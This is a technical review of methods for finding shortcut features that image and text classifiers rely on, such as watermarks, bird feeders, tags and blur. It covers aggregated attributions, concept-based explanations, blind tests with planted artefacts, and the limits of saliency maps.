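The researchers then chose 100 of the shortcuts and collected 75 photographs for each, a dataset they call Spurious ImageNet. They used the AUC to measure how well a network's class score separates these photographs from ordinary test images of the object. The more a network relies on the shortcuts, the lower its AUC. Some of the averages over the 100 classes are:

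| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with many more classes. The two ConvNeXt-L rows give the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture. Neuhaus and colleagues had expected an improvement because some of the shortcuts, such as flags and bird feeders, are separate classes in ImageNet-21k, so training on it pushes a network to tell a flag from a flagpole.

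A model can have a high AUC and still make many errors, because AUC only compares scores. For "quill", whose shortcut is handwriting, the ConvNeXt-L with extra training had an AUC of 0.93 but labelled more than 70% of the handwriting photographs "quill". The results were worse for hockey pucks, which are often too small to see in the training images. The same kind of network gave the label "puck" to all 75 photographs that had no puck.

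These error rates don't apply to handwriting or hockey pictures in general. The researchers took photographs from the top of the ranking by α and included only those that at least two of four chosen networks misclassified. This selection guarantees many errors, and it may also put networks that resemble those four at a disadvantage in the table.

A smaller check avoids this problem. Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, buildings on canals and US flags without looking at any network's output. The adversarially trained ResNet50 labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". These 21 mistakes in 30 photographs show that the shortcuts are real, but ten pictures per class give only a rough idea of how often they cause errors.

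They used the same photographs to test a repair called SpuFix, which subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the class score whenever it is positive:

new score = old score − sum over spurious components of max(α, 0)

Removing the component that seemed to represent the feeder or the flag cut the mistakes from 21 to seven, which is also good evidence for the diagnosis. The network's ImageNet accuracy dropped from 57.4% to 56.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues argue that the drop is partly desirable, since in some test images the object is not visible and the network can only be right by using the shortcut.

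### Crowd workers' judgments of single units

Neuhaus and colleagues built on an approach that examines units one at a time. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, also used the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained ResNet50. They ranked each unit by its average contribution to a class:

importance of unit j = (average activation of unit j over images assigned to the class) × w_j

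They took the top five units for each of 232 classes, giving 1,160 class-unit pairs. For each pair, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the five images that activated the unit most, their heatmaps, and versions of the images altered to activate the unit even more. The altered versions help when a heatmap is ambiguous. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, but the alteration amplified only the wires.

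The workers decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. A unit counted as "core" if most workers chose the main object, and as "spurious" if most chose either of the others. They found 160 spurious units in 93 classes. For space bars, miniskirts and seat belts, all five units were spurious.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labels to the other 768 classes. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that this took 137 workers, who each completed about 140 tasks at $0.10 per task and earned about $8 an hour. That comes to roughly 19,200 tasks, $1,920 and 240 hours.

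| | *Spurious Features Everywhere* | Salient ImageNet, all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Judged for each class | 10 components | 5 units |
| Judges | One researcher, then a second as a check | Five crowd workers, by majority |
| Labour | About 13 hours, plus the check | About 240 hours for 768 of the classes |
| Marked as spurious | 322 components in 233 classes | 630 units in 357 classes |

Salient ImageNet has more spurious features partly because it used a looser standard, which did not require workers to decide whether a feature could trigger the prediction without the object.

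Ranking by average contribution also favours features that occur throughout a class. A feeder that appears in 15% of the images raises the average much less than a beak that appears in nearly all of them, but the feeder can still account for a lot of the variation. When Neuhaus and colleagues compared the methods on the same network, the top five units for hummingbirds responded to very similar images, and none responded to the feeder. For the class "groom", four of the five units showed much the same thing, but crowd workers had labelled three of them spurious and one core.

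Salient ImageNet reports no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet. The comparison is one-sided because Neuhaus and colleagues chose those classes from their own findings, so it doesn't show how many shortcuts PCA missed. Singla and Feizi found more spurious units ranked fourth and fifth than ranked higher, which suggests that inspecting only the top five misses some.

To test whether networks depended on these features, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the regions that a unit's heatmap highlighted. An ordinary ResNet50 recognised 95.4% of the drakes (male ducks). Noise on a spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core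 region. This comparison is less informative than the clear result for drakes because it can pair the most damaging spurious region with the least damaging core one.

Whoever labels the units also has to decide what belongs to the object, and the same unit can be core for one class and spurious for another. Singla and colleagues found a unit that seems to respond to mountains and was core for "volcano" and "valley" but spurious for "ski" and "marmot". The workers' definition also makes a flame spurious for "matchstick", although a flame is decent evidence of a match and may be bright enough to hide the match.

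The labels also become less reliable when extended to more images. In the first study, workers confirmed in 95% of cases that the 65 images that most strongly activated a spurious unit showed the same feature. With 260 images, the figure was 86.8%.

### Tracing relevance through one unit

Images that strongly activate a unit show what it detects, but the network may not use everything the unit detects. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) extended LRP to show what one unit contributed to one decision. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) first runs LRP back to a hidden layer, which gives every unit there a relevance. It then sets every relevance to zero except that of the unit under study and continues back to the pixels.

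In the earlier LRP example, hidden neuron A passed its relevance to the ink mark and the lesion, and neuron B passed its relevance to the skin. CRP gives a separate map for each neuron, and the ordinary heatmap is the sum of the two maps.

Achtibat and colleagues also chose example images for a unit by its highest relevance to a prediction, rather than its highest activation. In VGG-16, a group of filters that all respond to buttons had partly similar activations on pictures of laptops and remote controls. But the filters for round buttons supported "remote control" and counted against "laptop", while a filter for keyboard layouts did the opposite. Clustering by relevance would separate these filters, which clustering by activation could merge.

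The researchers used CRP to investigate a picture from the ImageNet class "safe" with a watermark across the middle. The units most relevant in that region responded to white strokes in written characters. When they switched off the 20 most relevant filters one after another, the network's confidence changed, but it could still recognise the safe without the watermark, so the watermark was a secondary cue, at least in this picture.

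Next, they took one of the filters, number 361, and searched for other classes in which it was relevant. It had high relevance for similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. The watermarks are faint enough to miss. An analyst who finds an artefact in one class can use the same kind of search to find it in others, even if it appears in a different place.

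Filter 361 also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs. Deleting it would remove part of the watermark shortcut but might also make the model worse at recognising pumas and spider webs. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest correcting each class separately.

They also ran a user study in which people saw explanations and judged whether a black border around the picture had influenced the prediction. With CRP, participants were right in 89.1% of the cases where the border had influenced the prediction and 72.6% of the cases where it had not. With Grad-CAM, the next best method, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. Yet participants found the CRP explanations the least clear of all. The study is only partly relevant to moving artefacts, because the border was always in the same place and participants knew what to look for.

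### Typical and unusual decisions within a class

CRP explains single decisions. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, aggregated the relevance lists of all training images in a class. Their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), describes the lists ν by a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions:

p(ν) = λ_1 N(ν; μ_1, Σ_1) + λ_2 N(ν; μ_2, Σ_2) + …

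Each distribution represents one typical way of recognising the class. Its centre μ_i is the prototype, Σ_i describes how the units vary together, and λ_i is its share of the images. A new decision with a low p(ν) is unusual for the class. The difference ν − μ_i shows which units the network relied on more or less than usual. For one picture of a flamingo, for example, the network relied much more than usual on water and much less than usual on the colour red.

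An analyst can look for shortcuts both in the prototypes and among the unusual decisions. In the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic unit of the prototype responded to a grey watermark with Chinese characters. Searching for decisions with a low p(ν) would have missed these, because using the watermark is normal in this class. One group of unusual decisions came from pictures of cats sitting in cartons, where the network used the cat as evidence for the carton. When the mixture had more distributions, this group got its own prototype, so which decisions count as unusual depends on how many distributions the analyst chooses.

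Dreyer and colleagues report no test in which they removed the watermark or the cats. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* gives some outside evidence that the watermark can affect predictions, since pasting Chinese characters across the centre of other images lowered a network's accuracy.

PCX also found a shortcut with no fixed position. Many training pictures of milk cans, ties and red-breasted mergansers (a kind of duck) are low-resolution, and the network had learned to use blur as evidence for these classes. It treated an unrelated blurry photograph as a typical "Windsor tie". A pixel heatmap can't show this, but a hidden unit can respond to blur, and a person who sees that all the unit's example images are blurry has a good chance of recognising it. Singla and Feizi, however, think their own method may miss signals without a location, such as gender.

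The method needs a lot of data. With 512 units, as in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, each Σ_i contains 131,328 separate numbers, and an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 images to estimate them from. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few data points. An artefact in 1% of a class would appear in about 13 images, far too few to estimate a separate distribution for it reliably.

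They also compared relevance with activation by assigning images from eight related animal classes, such as eight kinds of cat, to prototypes. For a VGG-16, relevance lists from LRP gave the right prototype 56.4% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the better of two kinds of activation list. Chance would be 12.5% if the classes are equally common. LRP may do better partly because it starts from the score of a particular class, so the class's own weights shape the list.

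Later layers generally gave better results in these tests, but the border on the mountain bike pictures stood out most at the input. An analyst who doesn't know what kind of artefact to expect would therefore have to search several layers.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, combine layers by clustering the activations in each one and describing an image by the sequence of clusters it passes through. They tested this by planting a shortcut in a two-class version of CIFAR-10, where they usually gave cats a red patch and dogs a blue one. The network's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54% when they randomised the colours, so it was relying on the patch.

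Three paths accounted for nearly all of the 10,000 images that Kroeger and Bindschaedler analysed. One had 4,578 images, of which 4,576 had a blue patch and 4,526 showed a dog, so the path matched the colour even better than the animal. Another had about equal numbers of cats and dogs, with patches of various other colours. However, they knew the shortcut in advance, and they set the number of clusters in the last layer to three after noticing a region that matched neither the red cats nor the blue dogs.

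### Naming the units with a second model

Human labelling becomes impractical for networks with many thousands of units. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use a second model to describe them. For each unit, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most, 30 of them in the ImageNet experiments, and uses CRP to crop them to the relevant part. It passes the crops through a model such as CLIP, which represents pictures and text as lists of numbers of the same kind, and averages the results:

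ϑ = (F(x_1) + F(x_2) + … + F(x_m)) / m

Here x_1 to x_m are the crops and F is the second model. An analyst can then type "watermark" to find the units whose ϑ is most similar to the text. The score is the cosine similarity to the text minus the similarity to an empty description. CRP measures how much these units contributed to each decision, and the example images show where in the data the feature comes from.

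For an audit, the analyst writes one list of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts. SemanticLens scores each unit by how closely it matches an entry on either list. Units that match neither list are "unexpected", and a person should inspect those with high relevance because they may be shortcuts nobody thought to list.

Dreyer and colleagues applied the audit to melanoma classification, where the valid concepts can come from the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to check a mole's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. Unlike the overlap scores, such an audit doesn't need an outline of each lesion, and it could in principle detect a hair that crosses the mole. But it can't assess evolution, because a single photograph doesn't show change over time. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) is also about using interpretability methods to detect and mitigate spurious behaviour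 in medical models.

The labels can only be as good as the second model. Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP itself relied on a logo to recognise garbage trucks. If CLIP labels a unit that responds to that logo "garbage truck", an auditor would count the unit as a valid concept, and the shortcut would pass the audit because both models share it. Checking the example images of the most relevant "valid" units would be a sensible precaution, although it brings back some of the manual labour.

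Averaging also works poorly for units that respond to several things. Suppose CLIP represents whiskers as (1, 0) and watermarks as (0, 1), and a unit's 30 example images include 27 of whiskers and three of watermarks. The average is (0.9, 0.1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to whiskers and 0.11 to watermarks. A search for watermarks would probably miss this unit, even if the unit is decisive in a class full of watermarked images. Choosing the example images separately for each class, as Achtibat and colleagues do, would make the watermark easier to find. SemanticLens also scores how mixed a unit's examples are, which can help the analyst spot unreliable labels.

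Another option is to replace the units with features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a small extra network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one input. The hope is that each feature stands for a single concept. Dreyer and colleagues note that SemanticLens can describe these features in the same way, although they focus on ordinary units.

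## Blind tests with planted shortcuts

Aggregated attributions have led researchers to source tags, blue padding, bird feeders and blur, but these successes don't show how often such a search works. The detection rate is the number of shortcuts found divided by the number that exist, and nobody knows how many shortcuts a network trained on PASCAL or ImageNet uses. A search that finds ten has a detection rate of 100% if the network uses ten and 1% if it uses a thousand. Researchers are probably also less likely to publish a search that found nothing.

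Planting a shortcut gets around this problem. Researchers add an artefact to the training images of one class, train a model, confirm that the model relies on the artefact, and then check whether the explanations reveal it. Because they know which shortcut the model uses, they can count misses, and they can count false alarms by explaining clean models that don't use the artefact. The coloured digits in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* were a small test of this kind, in which τ missed the shortcut for one digit. A test is blind if the person reading the explanations doesn't know what to look for, as is usually the case when an analyst examines a new model.

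### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted artefacts in three image datasets: hand X-rays in five age groups (12,282 for training), knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis (5,778 for training), and photographs of ten dog breeds. The artefacts were a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The tag and stripes are easy to see, but the blur is not. Each artefact was paired with a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children before puberty.

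To confirm that a model relied on an artefact, they calculated a spurious score for the artefact and its class j:

spurious score = P(model predicts j with the artefact added, given that it predicted another class without it)

If a model assigns 100 X-rays to other classes and adding the tag changes 90 of those predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Models with a score above 0.85 counted as spurious, and models with scores below 0.1 for every artefact and class counted as normal. The test covers only strong reliance, because a model that uses a watermark as a minor cue would probably score between these limits.

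They computed maps with plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of an image) and Guided Backprop (which discards negative values at certain points of the backward pass). They compared maps by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. Unrelated natural images score below 0.005.

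| Measure | Maps compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | Spurious model on images with the artefact, and an ideal map that marks only the artefact | The map reveals the shortcut |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models, both on images without the artefact | The spurious model looks normal |
| False alarm | Normal and spurious models, both on images with the artefact | The normal model looks spurious |
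| False alarm against the ideal | Normal model on images with the artefact, and the ideal map | The normal model looks spurious |

These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Artefact and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
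| Tag: false alarm against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known shortcut | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

When a model relied on the tag and the image contained it, the maps were moderately or strongly similar to the ideal map. For blur, the similarity was weak with every method.

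More worryingly, the maps also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag for normal models that ignored it. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal models were slightly closer to the ideal map (0.76) than those of models that relied on the tag (0.71). This may be partly because SSIM compares whole pictures. The ideal map is blank except at the tag, so any map with large dark areas will match much of it.

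The "cause for concern" results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't alert anyone to an unknown tag. But similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39 are weak on the paper's scale, so the maps of spurious and normal models did differ. An analyst with only one model can't see this difference, though, and it wouldn't reveal a tag that isn't in the picture. The paper's tables also give no similarity score for two normal models trained from different random starting points, whose maps might differ just as much.

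*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a measure that can be compared across all types of explanation, whereas Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM for maps and statistical tests for the other types.

### From single maps to aggregated ones

Adebayo and colleagues assumed an analyst who inspects maps one at a time, and they did not average, cluster or rank the maps. Only some of their results apply to aggregation.

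The "cause for concern" measure covers only images without the artefact. But an analyst who aggregates maps over the model's training data would include the tagged images. All the pre-puberty X-rays would have a tag, and if the tag were always in the same place, the mean heatmap for that class would be bright there. The values for the known shortcut are therefore a better guide to whether aggregation would work. The pessimistic result applies if the analyst has only clean images, for example from another hospital.

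Aggregating the maps does not reduce the false alarms. If a normal model's maps highlight the tag in every tagged image, their average will highlight it too, and clustering may cleanly separate tagged from untagged images.

Averaging saliency maps could in principle bring out a faint but consistent signal from blur. But the averaged map would only show a slightly brighter background, which looks like ordinary use of context, so someone would still have to think of blur as a possible shortcut.

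Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user supplies as example images. When they tested for each shortcut, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. It produced no false alarms. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as parts of the hand, the scores of spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable.

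A related method, ACE, doesn't need a user to name the concepts because it cuts images into segments and clusters them. Of the methods in the study, it is the closest to an aggregated search. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the tested images and was ineffective for stripes and blur. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that ACE may therefore miss hidden shortcuts. Isolating the tag in a quarter of the images might still be enough to form a cluster, but they don't report testing this.

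### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They judged dog-breed classifiers and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a model for use. The researchers told a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and left the others uninformed. The median ratings were:

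| Explanation shown | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed people with TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. The maps seem to have raised some doubt among uninformed people, but not enough for them to reject it. Those who saw the maps rated it 3, while those who saw only its predictions rated it 4, and the paper marks this result as statistically significant. A rating is an indirect measure, though, because people may distrust a model without having spotted the shortcut.

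Nobody in this experiment saw maps sorted or grouped by a program. The dermatologist who rejected a melanoma model saw such maps, but was only one person and had no sound model for comparison. Repeating the experiment with clustered maps would show whether aggregation helps people who don't know what to look for.

### Planted words in reviews and comments

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted invented words in three collections of text: short sentences from film reviews, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They used three kinds of rule, here with A and B as the invented words:

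- A single word determines the label, so A means one label and B means the other.
- A or B determines the label only if a third invented word is also present.
- A and B are both present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-word rules imitate real shortcuts. For example, film-review classifiers learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", where neither "3" nor "10" is enough on its own.

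Bastings and colleagues made each dataset 20% larger by adding texts that followed the rule. Models trained on the larger datasets labeled at least 99.7% of new texts correctly when only the rule predicted the label, while models trained on the original data got 50%. The invented words were therefore the most important ones, so a good attribution method should rank them at the top. Precision is the share of the top k words that belong to the rule, where k is the number of words in the rule.

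They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the nine combinations of dataset and rule:

| Attribution method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the list | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the list | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

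The first two rows use the same gradients. Both models represent a word as a list of numbers, so each word has one derivative per number. The analyst has to reduce these derivatives to a single score. If they are 3 and −3, their mean is 0, but their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) is about 4.2. Taking the mean can make an influential word look irrelevant because opposite signs cancel.

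For one film review, the gradient method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word, LIME and gradient times input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a score in between. If the methods' scores differ this much in many reviews, a tally of suspicious names will depend on which method the analyst uses.

A tally could still reveal the shortcut even though most single explanations miss it, provided that the errors are spread over many different words. In the short reviews, gradient times input ranked the single planted word first in only 29% of the texts that contained it. If a sixth of all texts contain a planted word, as in the training data, A and B each come first in about 2.4% of all texts. An ordinary word would rank above them in the tally only if it came first more often than that.

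A tally would give both A and B high totals, because every text that follows the rule about order contains both words, but it wouldn't show that their order matters. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that attributions don't show how features interact. They also computed all their results from a single run, so the smaller differences between methods may be due to chance.

### SpRAy on shortcuts with known labels

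In an April 2026 study, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, which does aggregate saliency maps. Many techniques for repairing a model require labels showing which training images contain the shortcut, and researchers usually assume that these labels are available. Delzer and Bender instead obtained the labels with SpRAy and compared them with the correct ones.

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
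| Squares (artificial) | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early or a growing stage? | Size of the follicle |

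They made two versions of each dataset except Follicles, with 1,000 images per version for training and validation. In the symmetric version, the shortcut predicts the label in 98% of the images in both classes. In the asymmetric version, only one class is skewed in this way, and the other is evenly split. They used Follicles unchanged because it already contained a natural shortcut.

The networks relied heavily on most of the planted shortcuts. On symmetric Squares, for example, the network classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly but only 51.1% of the images in a balanced test set.

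For SpRAy, Delzer and Bender computed attributions in hidden layers and clustered them. In the symmetric versions, each class had 500 images, including ten counterexamples in which the shortcut pointed to the wrong label. Their published percentages imply these results:

| Class | Images SpRAy labelled as counterexamples | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, dark | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, bright | 11 | 9 |
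| CelebA, not smiling | 30 | 6 |
| CelebA, smiling | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, healthy | No usable labels | – |
| Camelyon17, metastases | 11 | 8 |
| CelebA, blond and not blond | No usable labels | – |

Among the asymmetric versions, the labels were almost perfect on Squares. On Camelyon17, about two-thirds of the labels for healthy tissue were right, compared with half for guessing. SpRAy produced no usable labels for asymmetric Smiling or Blond. On Follicles, between 63% and 97% of the labels were right, depending on the group, although the group sizes in the paper's text and results table don't match. Overall, the labels were good enough for repairs in five of the nine versions.

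Inaccurate labels can still help reveal a shortcut. Of the 30 images that SpRAy picked out from the photos of people who weren't smiling, six had a bold watermark, whereas 30 random ones would include 0.6 such images on average. An analyst who looked through SpRAy's 30 images might well notice the watermark.

But this test was not blind, because Delzer and Bender knew each shortcut and tried many settings until the clusters matched it. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they drew the boundaries by hand in ViRelAy. They doubt that someone who didn't know the shortcut could get the same results. Another reason for the failure on gender is that the networks relied on it less than on the other planted shortcuts, so there was less of a distinct strategy to find.

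They then used the labels to repair the networks. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on groups of equal size, and Group DRO retrains the whole network with more weight on groups it gets wrong. P-ClArC is the projection method from *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, here followed by more training, and RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to the shortcut's direction. The table shows accuracy averaged over the groups and over the five versions with usable labels. Without repair, this average was 63.7%.

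| Repair method | With correct labels | With SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |

On average, SpRAy's labels preserved most of the benefit for every method except DFR, but individual results varied widely. On Follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels reached 68.8%, less than the unrepaired network's 72.5%. On symmetric Squares, it did better with SpRAy labels than with the correct ones (86.8% versus 79.6%), which is hard to explain unless chance played a large part. In most versions, the validation set had only two counterexamples per affected class, too few to choose reliably between settings.

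Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which needs no such labels, did best, with an average of 85.0%. It alters images until the network's prediction changes, has a teacher check whether the correct answer has changed too, and trains the network on the images whose correct answer stayed the same. The teacher in these experiments was a model trained on balanced data, so CFKD also had help that an analyst might lack. Bender is one of CFKD's developers.

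### Maps that barely depend on the model

The false alarms in the X-ray experiment suggest that some methods highlight whatever is conspicuous, whether or not the model uses it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. A map that explains what the network has learned should then change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did, but maps from Guided Backprop and from a combination of Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM stayed the same however many layers were random. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, and Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of the input.

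They point out that Guided Backprop's maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Printed letters have sharp edges, so this may be why the method was best at finding the known tag in the hand X-rays but also gave the most false alarms.

Randomising the network's weights scrambled the signs of integrated gradients and gradient times input attributions almost at once, but their absolute values still traced the outline of a bird. Tallies and averages of saliency maps often use absolute values, so they keep the outline and discard the signs, which were the part that depended on the network. One version of LRP is equivalent to gradient times input in certain simple networks, so it has the same weakness there.

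Analysts can run the same check on an aggregate by recomputing the mean heatmap or the clusters for a network with random weights. If the corner is still bright or the tagged images still form their own cluster, the pattern is not evidence of what the network learned.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a limit on complete and linear methods, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, that applies even if they pass these checks. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. If the class of possible models is flexible enough, any attribution that a feature could receive can occur with any model behaviour near the input.

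Suppose a model's score depends only on how dark an ink mark is, from 0 (no mark) to 1 (black). As the mark darkens, model A's score rises steadily from 0 to 1, while model B's rises from 0 to 1.5 at grey and then falls to 1 at black. A complete method with "no mark" as its reference gives a black mark an attribution of 1 in both models, but slightly lightening the black mark lowers the score in model A and raises it in model B. A test that uses only the attribution can't distinguish the models and may do no better than random guessing.

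In this example, the attribution correctly shows what happens if the mark disappears, which is usually what an analyst wants to know about an artefact. It may not do so when many features interact. The theorem also covers only one feature of one input, and maps of many inputs contain more information about a model than one map does. It shows that awkward models exist, but not that training produces them. So the theorem doesn't prove that aggregation fails, but it is a good reason not to treat attributions as proof.

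*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is about ranking features that are strongly correlated with each other. Suppose two newsgroup classifiers are equally accurate, but one relies mainly on "Host" and the other mainly on "Posting". Ranking the words correctly for each model produces two different orders, so the ranking isn't stable. Using the same ranking for both would be wrong about one of them, unless it left the order of the two words open. An analyst can still rank the features of one particular model, but the ranking may not hold after retraining.

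People who control a model can also deliberately make its attributions misleading.

### Missing clusters and misleading ones

Even if every map is accurate, clustering can miss a shortcut that appears throughout a class, such as the tag on the pre-puberty X-rays. Delzer and Bender had a similar difficulty with the CelebA watermark. They expected better results because SpRAy's best-known success was finding a copyright tag. But that tag appeared in only some of the horse photographs, whereas every CelebA image had a watermark and only its opacity varied. The small number of counterexamples may also have contributed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

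Diffuse cues have no outline for a saliency map to mark, which is consistent with the poor results for blur and for the colour cast in the tissue images. But SpRAy handled the background brightness in Squares, which is also diffuse, almost perfectly. Delzer and Bender got the clearest brightness clusters from an intermediate layer, while a layer near the output split the images into less meaningful groups. A diffuse cue can therefore form a cluster if it is simple and the analyst picks the right layer.

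Clusters can also form around the wrong feature. Some healthy tissue images had a black bar across part of them, and SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of their colour. On CelebA Blond, the clusters often followed the background colour rather than the person's gender. Delzer and Bender didn't test whether the networks relied on either feature. An analyst who found the black bar might remove it and conclude that the model was fixed, even though the colour cast remained.

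The way clusters are plotted can also mislead. Delzer and Bender compared t-SNE with UMAP, another method that plots similar items close together. UMAP separated the groups more sharply, but it tended to break the largest group into several pieces, which a reader could mistake for separate strategies.

### Testing hypotheses and choosing better maps

Defenders of aggregation can reply that it only has to suggest hypotheses, which intervention tests then confirm or reject, as they did for the horse tag and the aeroplane padding. This works well for false alarms. If a normal model's heatmaps highlight a hospital tag, deleting the tag will show that the model doesn't rely on it, and the analyst will have lost only an hour. Intervention tests don't help with missed shortcuts, because nobody tests a feature that no map or cluster has suggested. They also work less well for features that are hard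 to edit, such as a person's apparent gender, because changing it in a photograph changes many other things too.

Another reply is that better attribution methods can replace bad ones without changing the rest of the procedure. The BERT results support this, since combining the same gradients differently raised precision from 0.34–0.46 to at least 0.87. But the version that was best for BERT did badly in most tests on the LSTM. The sensible approach is to plant a few shortcuts in one's own data, train the same type of model, and use the method that finds them. Bastings and colleagues designed their procedure for this purpose.

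Heatmaps that look better don't necessarily cluster better. Delzer and Bender found that their CelebA heatmaps were easy to interpret but clustered badly, while some unattractive maps of Squares clustered very well. They suspect that the maps mainly need to be consistent within each group and different between groups.

### Looking at errors instead of maps

An analyst can also look for shortcuts without explanations, by checking what a model's errors have in common. Just Train Twice, a repair method based on this idea, first trains a weak model. It then treats the examples this model gets wrong as a stand-in for the counterexamples and gives them more weight when training the final model. Delzer and Bender describe the method but didn't include it in their comparison. They write that they know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy except labelling by hand, although errors can also provide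 rough labels.

Their published accuracies allow a partial comparison. Each symmetric version had 200 validation images, including four counterexamples. From the overall accuracy and the average over the groups, one can work out how many of the errors were counterexamples:

| Dataset (symmetric version) | Errors among 200 validation images | Of these, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | 5 | 4 |
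| Camelyon17 | 2 | 2 |
| CelebA Smiling | 12 | 4 |
| CelebA Blond | 16 | 2 |

On Squares and Camelyon17, nearly every error was a counterexample, and an analyst could find these errors without heatmaps, clustering or choosing a layer. On Camelyon17, the errors point to the colour cast more directly than SpRAy's clusters of healthy tissue did. The analyst would still have to work out what the misclassified images had in common, which is hard with only two of them. On CelebA Blond, where the network relied less on the shortcut, most errors had other causes.

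The errors must come from images that the network hasn't trained on. Most of Delzer and Bender's networks had memorised their training images, including the counterexamples, and made no errors on them. This is why Just Train Twice starts with a weak model.

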